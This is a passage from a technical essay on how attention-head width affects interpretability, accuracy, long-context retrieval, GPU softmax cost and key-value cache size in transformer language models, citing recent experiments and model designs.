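| Whether heads attend differently | Compare their attention patterns | Allow for how sharp the patterns are |

*What Drives Compositional Generalization in Visual Generative Models?* (2025) applies a version of the first method to models that generate images and video. The researchers take pairs of examples that differ in one feature, such as colour or shape, and measure how removing a head changes the model's representation of the difference. They call the head polysemantic if the effect passes a fixed threshold for more than one feature. Pairs of sentences could be used the same way in a language model. But a narrow head usually contributes less to the model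 than a wide one, so its effects would pass the threshold less often, and it would look monosemantic just because it was small.

For the second, *Rethinking Contextualization by Reinterpreting Attention Head Channels* already provides an automatic score, but its three singular vectors per head would cover 19% of the vectors in a head of width 16 and only 5% in a head of width 64. The text should also be varied, because heads can behave quite differently on broad data than on a specific dataset, according to an article about HeadVis on Anthropic's Transformer Circuits Thread.

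Using several measures matters because they can disagree. In one experiment, Gao and colleagues forced every node in a circuit to take one of two values, since a feature that is either on or off is easier to explain. Making the weights sparser shrank the circuits but generally made them perform worse under this restriction. Small circuits should also be checked for faithfulness, since *Weight-Sparse Circuits May Be Interpretable Yet Unfaithful* shows that pruning can produce small circuits that don't match the original model.

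The experiment also needs a baseline for the effect of simply dividing functions into smaller groups. Researchers could divide the values of each head in the trained width-64 model into four sets of 16, keeping the same attention pattern for all four. The four outputs add up to exactly the original head's output, so the model doesn't change. Researchers would then score these pieces as separate heads, without knowing which model they came from. The way the values are divided affects the result, so researchers should choose the division that makes the pieces easiest to interpret.

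If heads trained at width 16 scored no better than these pieces, training with narrow heads would have achieved only what can be done to an ordinary model after training. If they scored clearly better and each job needed no more heads in total, narrow heads would have separated functions that wide heads mix. The narrow heads might also score better individually while each job became spread over more of them. Binding each transcoder feature to a single head, as Jermyn and colleagues did, would help detect this.

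## What narrower heads cost in capability and speed

In most experiments, the width of attention heads has had little effect on how well a model predicts ordinary text. It has had a larger effect on how well the model finds information in long texts, where wide heads do better. Narrow heads also add work that GPUs do slowly, even when the number of parameters stays the same.

### Loss and accuracy in small models

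In *SAS*, Zheng, Sun and colleagues (2025) trained a 125-million-parameter language model with a residual width of 768, varying the number of heads per layer from 1 to 96. Perplexity (the exponential of the loss, so lower is better) fell from 6.08 with one head of width 768 to 5.82 with 12 heads of width 64, then rose gradually as the heads became narrower still. They plot this rise without giving values. Going from 12 heads to one raised the loss by about 0.04, or 2.5%. Perplexity varied by only about 0.04 between three runs of the 12-head design, so the 0.26 difference in perplexity between one head and 12 is unlikely to be chance, but smaller differences could be.

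Bhojanapalli and colleagues had found a similar pattern in BERT-large, which has a residual width of 1,024. All three versions had 336 million parameters:

| Heads | Head width | Answering questions about a passage (SQuAD F1) | Judging whether one sentence follows from another (MNLI accuracy) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 128 | 90.89 | 85.0 |
| 16 | 64 | 90.61 | 84.5 |
| 32 | 32 | 90.45 | 84.4 |

Making the heads a quarter as wide cost less than half a point on SQuAD and about half a point on MNLI.

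They also trained six-layer language models with a residual width of 256. Under the usual rule for head width, using more than 16 heads made these models worse. When they fixed the head width at 32, performance kept improving as they raised the number of heads from 4 to 70. Each extra head added parameters when head width was fixed, so they enlarged other parts of the comparison models to match.

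Two of their BERT models give a cleaner comparison of head widths because both have 218 million parameters. The model with 16 heads of width 128 scored 90.43 on SQuAD, and the one with 8 heads of width 256 scored 90.33. Their MNLI scores were the same, so splitting the same total attention width into more, narrower heads made little difference.

The best head width was 128 in BERT-large, 64 in the model of Zheng and colleagues and about 16 in the six-layer models. The best width thus varied eightfold, while the best number of heads ranged only from 8 to 16. Width relative to the residual stream may therefore matter more than absolute width, though three models are too few to establish a rule. If relative width does matter more, 128 heads of width 16 in a stream of 2,048 dimensions would be far too narrow for the best performance.

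An experiment in *Performance-Efficiency Tradeoffs in Transformers* (2025) is more favourable to narrow heads. The researchers shrank six-layer language models either by keeping eight heads and narrowing them, or by keeping the heads at width 64 and removing some. The residual width was always the number of heads times their width, so a model with a residual width of 128 could have eight heads of width 16 or two of width 64, with the same number of parameters. Narrowing the heads raised the loss less than removing them, so very small models seem to need several heads more than they need wide ones.

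More heads don't always help. *Choosing the Number of Attention Heads from Intrinsic Dimension* (2026) compared small text classifiers with 10 and 32 heads. The 10-head classifier had 69% fewer attention parameters but judged the sentiment of sentences about as accurately (82.13%, compared with 81.95% for the 32-head classifier).

### Long texts

Tokui, Yamaguchi and Kobayashi (2026) ran the largest sweep of head dimension in *Head Dimension Matters in Language Models for Long-Context Retrieval*. They trained models with 0.6 billion and 3 billion parameters on 100 billion tokens, then on 8 billion more in sequences of 262,144 tokens. They kept the total width of the heads fixed, so models with wider heads had fewer of them. They tested the models on RULER, a set of 13 tasks such as finding a fact hidden in irrelevant text, with inputs from 4,096 to 262,144 tokens long.

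| | Width 128 | Width 256 | Width 512 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Loss after first stage, 0.6B | 1.908 | 1.908 | 1.913 |
| Loss after first stage, 3B | 1.705 | 1.704 | 1.700 |
| RULER score, 0.6B | 31.3 | 35.5 | 41.2 |
| RULER score, 3B | 35.9 | 36.7 | 50.9 |

The loss barely changed with head width, and the 3B models showed no clear trend on short tasks after fine-tuning. The differences in loss are small partly because Tokui and colleagues changed the head width in only one layer in four. The other layers attend only to the last 512 tokens, and their heads were always 256 wide.

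The differences on RULER are much larger but less certain than they look. The standard deviation between runs of the 0.6B models was 4 to 8 points, and each 3B model had only one run. But the widest heads had the best average score at every context length for both model sizes, which would be unlikely if width had no effect.

Three of the 0.6B designs had eight heads each but divided their width differently. The design with queries and keys of width 128 and values of width 512 scored 31.3. The one with width 256 throughout scored 35.5, and the one with queries and keys of width 512 and values of width 128 scored 37.8. Computing where to attend therefore seems to need more width than moving the information, as the rank limit on attention patterns would suggest.

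Position encoding may exaggerate the effect. Every head in the layers that Tokui and colleagues varied uses RoPE on 64 dimensions, whatever its width. RoPE rotates these dimensions in pairs, and with their settings every pair makes a full turn within about 550 tokens, so the rotated dimensions help little in matching content thousands of tokens away. A head of width 128 has 64 dimensions left for this, while one of width 512 has 448, seven times as many. Rotating fewer dimensions in the narrower heads might reduce the difference.

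Tokui and colleagues also counted retrieval heads, which score above a threshold for retrieving the hidden fact. The 0.6B models had about 7 among 96 heads of width 128, 8 among 48 heads of width 256, and 6 among 24 heads of width 512. Narrowing the heads did not spread retrieval over more of them, at least by this measure. Someone studying retrieval in a model with narrower heads would therefore have a similar number of heads to inspect, but the model would be less capable.

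Another experiment froze all the attention matrices during the long-text stage. Training the rest of the model then improved the RULER score by 7.4 points at width 512, by 4.0 at width 256 and not at all at width 128. Training the attention matrices as well added about 2 points at every width. Wider heads therefore seem to help partly by letting the embeddings and MLPs adapt better. In models with wider heads, the residual stream also generally used more independent directions in the middle layers, so head width can affect how the stream represents information.

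These results don't show how much worse a head of width 16 would be, since the narrowest heads in the sweep were 128 wide. The older experiments can't either. Zheng and colleagues, for instance, trained on sequences of 512 tokens, which are too short to reveal a weakness at long range.

### Why more heads mean more softmax work

Narrow heads can be slower even with the same number of parameters. Take a layer with 4,096 tokens and 2,048 attention dimensions in total. Computing the scores takes 2,048 multiplications for each pair of tokens, or about 34 billion altogether, however many heads there are. But each head applies its own softmax to its own scores:

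16 heads of width 128: 16 × 4,096² ≈ 268 million scores

128 heads of width 16: 128 × 4,096² ≈ 2.1 billion scores

(A language model needs only about half of these, because tokens don't attend to later ones.)

GPUs do this extra work slowly because their fastest units only multiply matrices, so softmax has to run on the rest of the chip. The matrix units on an H100 are about 16.5 times as fast as the rest, according to the figures Gao and colleagues use.

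Each attention score takes about 4 × d_head matrix operations, half to compute the score and half to weight the corresponding value vector. At width 128, that is 512 operations, and in the time the matrix units take to do them, the rest of the chip can do about 31 non-matrix operations. At width 16, there are only 64 matrix operations, which leaves time for about four non-matrix ones.

Softmax needs several operations per score, including a subtraction, an addition and an exponential, which is slower than ordinary arithmetic. Most of this work can run alongside the matrix multiplications when heads have width 128, but at width 16 it probably takes longer than they do. This estimate assumes that the parts of the chip that handle softmax and matrix multiplication both run at full speed, but Gao and colleagues' models did run less efficiently with heads of width 16.

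Memory is less of a problem. Storing every score as a 16-bit number would take about 0.5 GB per layer with 16 heads and 4.3 GB with 128. FlashAttention, a common method of computing attention, avoids this by processing the scores in blocks. Singh (2026), in *Not All Attention Is Equal*, notes that its memory use grows only in proportion to the length of the text. For one head of width d and a text of L tokens, Singh gives the traffic to and from the GPU's main memory as

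traffic of order L² × d² / M

where M is the size of the chip's fast memory. Adding up h heads gives L² × (h × d) × d / M. If h × d is fixed, this total falls as the heads get narrower, so memory traffic is unlikely to be what slows them down.

Narrow heads slow a model most when it trains on long texts or reads long prompts, because softmax work grows with the square of the text's length, while the work in the MLPs grows only in proportion to it. They slow it less when it writes one token at a time. *Latest Exact Match Attention* (2026) points out that the speed of generating a single sequence depends mainly on how fast the GPU can read the model's weights and stored keys and values.

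Unusual head widths can also limit which attention software a model can use. Google's Gemma 4 models use heads of different sizes in different layers. According to *Storing the Gemma 4 K=V Cache Once* (2026), this forces vLLM, a popular program for running language models, to use a particular attention backend on Nvidia's A100, where FlashAttention-4 is not available. Mixing head widths within a layer, which might suit functions of different sizes, could cause similar problems.

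A model can have more heads without narrowing them by simulating them. Zheng and colleagues use small networks to turn 12 heads of width 64 into 36 heads with queries and keys 96 wide. This lowered perplexity from 5.82 to 5.65 with few extra parameters. Each training step took 206 milliseconds instead of 107, but the increase was only about 35% in a model with 2.7 billion parameters. The simulated heads are mixtures of the original ones, which would make it harder to study each head separately.

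### The key-value cache

A language model stores the keys and values of earlier tokens in a key-value cache so that it doesn't have to recompute them for each new token. Each layer adds 2 × h_kv × d_head numbers to the cache per token, where h_kv is the number of key-value heads. Narrowing the heads doesn't change the cache's size if the number of heads rises in proportion and the same number of query heads share each key-value head.

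Keeping narrow heads independent takes more memory. In the example above, giving each of the 128 heads its own keys and values means storing 4,096 numbers per token in every layer. If groups of eight query heads share keys and values, as in gpt-oss, this falls to 512, but the heads become less independent.

Designers have strong reasons to shrink the cache. *DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash* (2026) describes a model with 552 billion backbone parameters whose cache for the full context takes 890 bytes per token, about a quarter of its predecessor's. GPT-2 small would need about 37,000 bytes per token with 16-bit numbers. The developers wanted to reduce the cost of running agents on very long inputs, where storing and moving the cache had become a major bottleneck.

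Wide heads may also be easier to compress after training. *RACE* (2026) compared three models of about 245 million parameters, with 4 heads of width 256, 8 of width 128 and 16 of width 64. The models had similar perplexity before compression. When the researchers removed pairs of dimensions that RoPE rotates together, the models with wider heads kept more of their performance under heavy compression. A head of width 256 has 128 such pairs, one of width 64 has 32, and one of width 16 would have only eight.

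### Head widths in current models

Some leading open-weight models now have much wider heads than those of a few years ago. *DeepSeek-V4* (2026) lists a width of 512 for the main attention heads in both of its models. The usual rule, which divides the residual width by the number of query heads, would make them much narrower. The smaller model, Flash, has a residual width of 4,096 and 64 query heads, so its heads would be 64 wide. The larger, Pro, has a residual width of 7,168 and 128 query heads, so its heads would be 56 wide.

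These models also show one way to limit the softmax computation that many heads require. In one of the two kinds of attention in DeepSeek-V4-Flash, each token attends to 512 selected entries instead of the whole context. A separate set of 64 heads, each 128 wide, helps choose those entries.

Gemma 4's layers that attend to the whole context also have heads of width 512, judging from how *Storing the Gemma 4 K=V Cache Once* describes their cache. These layers use the same numbers for keys and values, except that RoPE rotates a quarter of each key. The cache therefore needs one copy of 384 numbers and both the rotated and unrotated versions of the other 128, for a total of 640 instead of 1,024. This matches the 37.5% saving in the *Gemma 4 Technical Report* (2026), which gives the memory used by long contexts as the reason for the design.

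*When is Warmstarting Effective for Scaling Language Models?* (2026) gives a practical reason for keeping head width fixed and adding heads as models grow. When researchers initialize a larger model with a smaller one's weights, adding whole heads keeps the old queries, keys and values in matching positions, while widening the heads can mix them up.

These reasons don't concern interpretability, but they mean that a developer who adopted heads of width 16 would give up more than a comparison with GPT-2 suggests, because the alternative could be a head 32 times as wide.

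### Compared with other interpretability constraints

Head width had little effect on loss in the models of Tokui and colleagues. The largest difference between widths was about 0.005, while increasing the models from 0.6 billion to 3 billion parameters lowered the loss by about 0.2. By that standard, the difference between widths is worth roughly 4% more parameters. This comparison covers only widths of 128 and above, in a quarter of the layers, and leaves out the poorer retrieval and extra softmax computation that come with narrower heads.

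Some restrictions on connections raise loss by similarly small amounts. Draye and colleagues allowed an increase of less than 2% when they closed most connections between tokens, and Kerce and Fox measured increases of 2.5% to 7.9% from limiting how heads mix. These percentages aren't directly comparable, because the two teams used different baselines and models of very different sizes.

Limiting each head to one earlier token hurts performance more. *Latest Exact Match Attention* does this mainly to process long texts more efficiently, but it also makes explicit how information moves between tokens. In a small model trained to recall pairs, the attention weights directly show the two steps of induction, whereas an ordinary transformer also puts some attention on irrelevant tokens. In language models with at least 77 million parameters, ordinary transformers matched the restricted models'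 loss with 55–57% as many parameters. Training data grew in proportion to model size, so the restricted models needed about three times as much training compute for the same loss. For weight sparsity, Gao and colleagues estimate 100 to 1,000 times as much.
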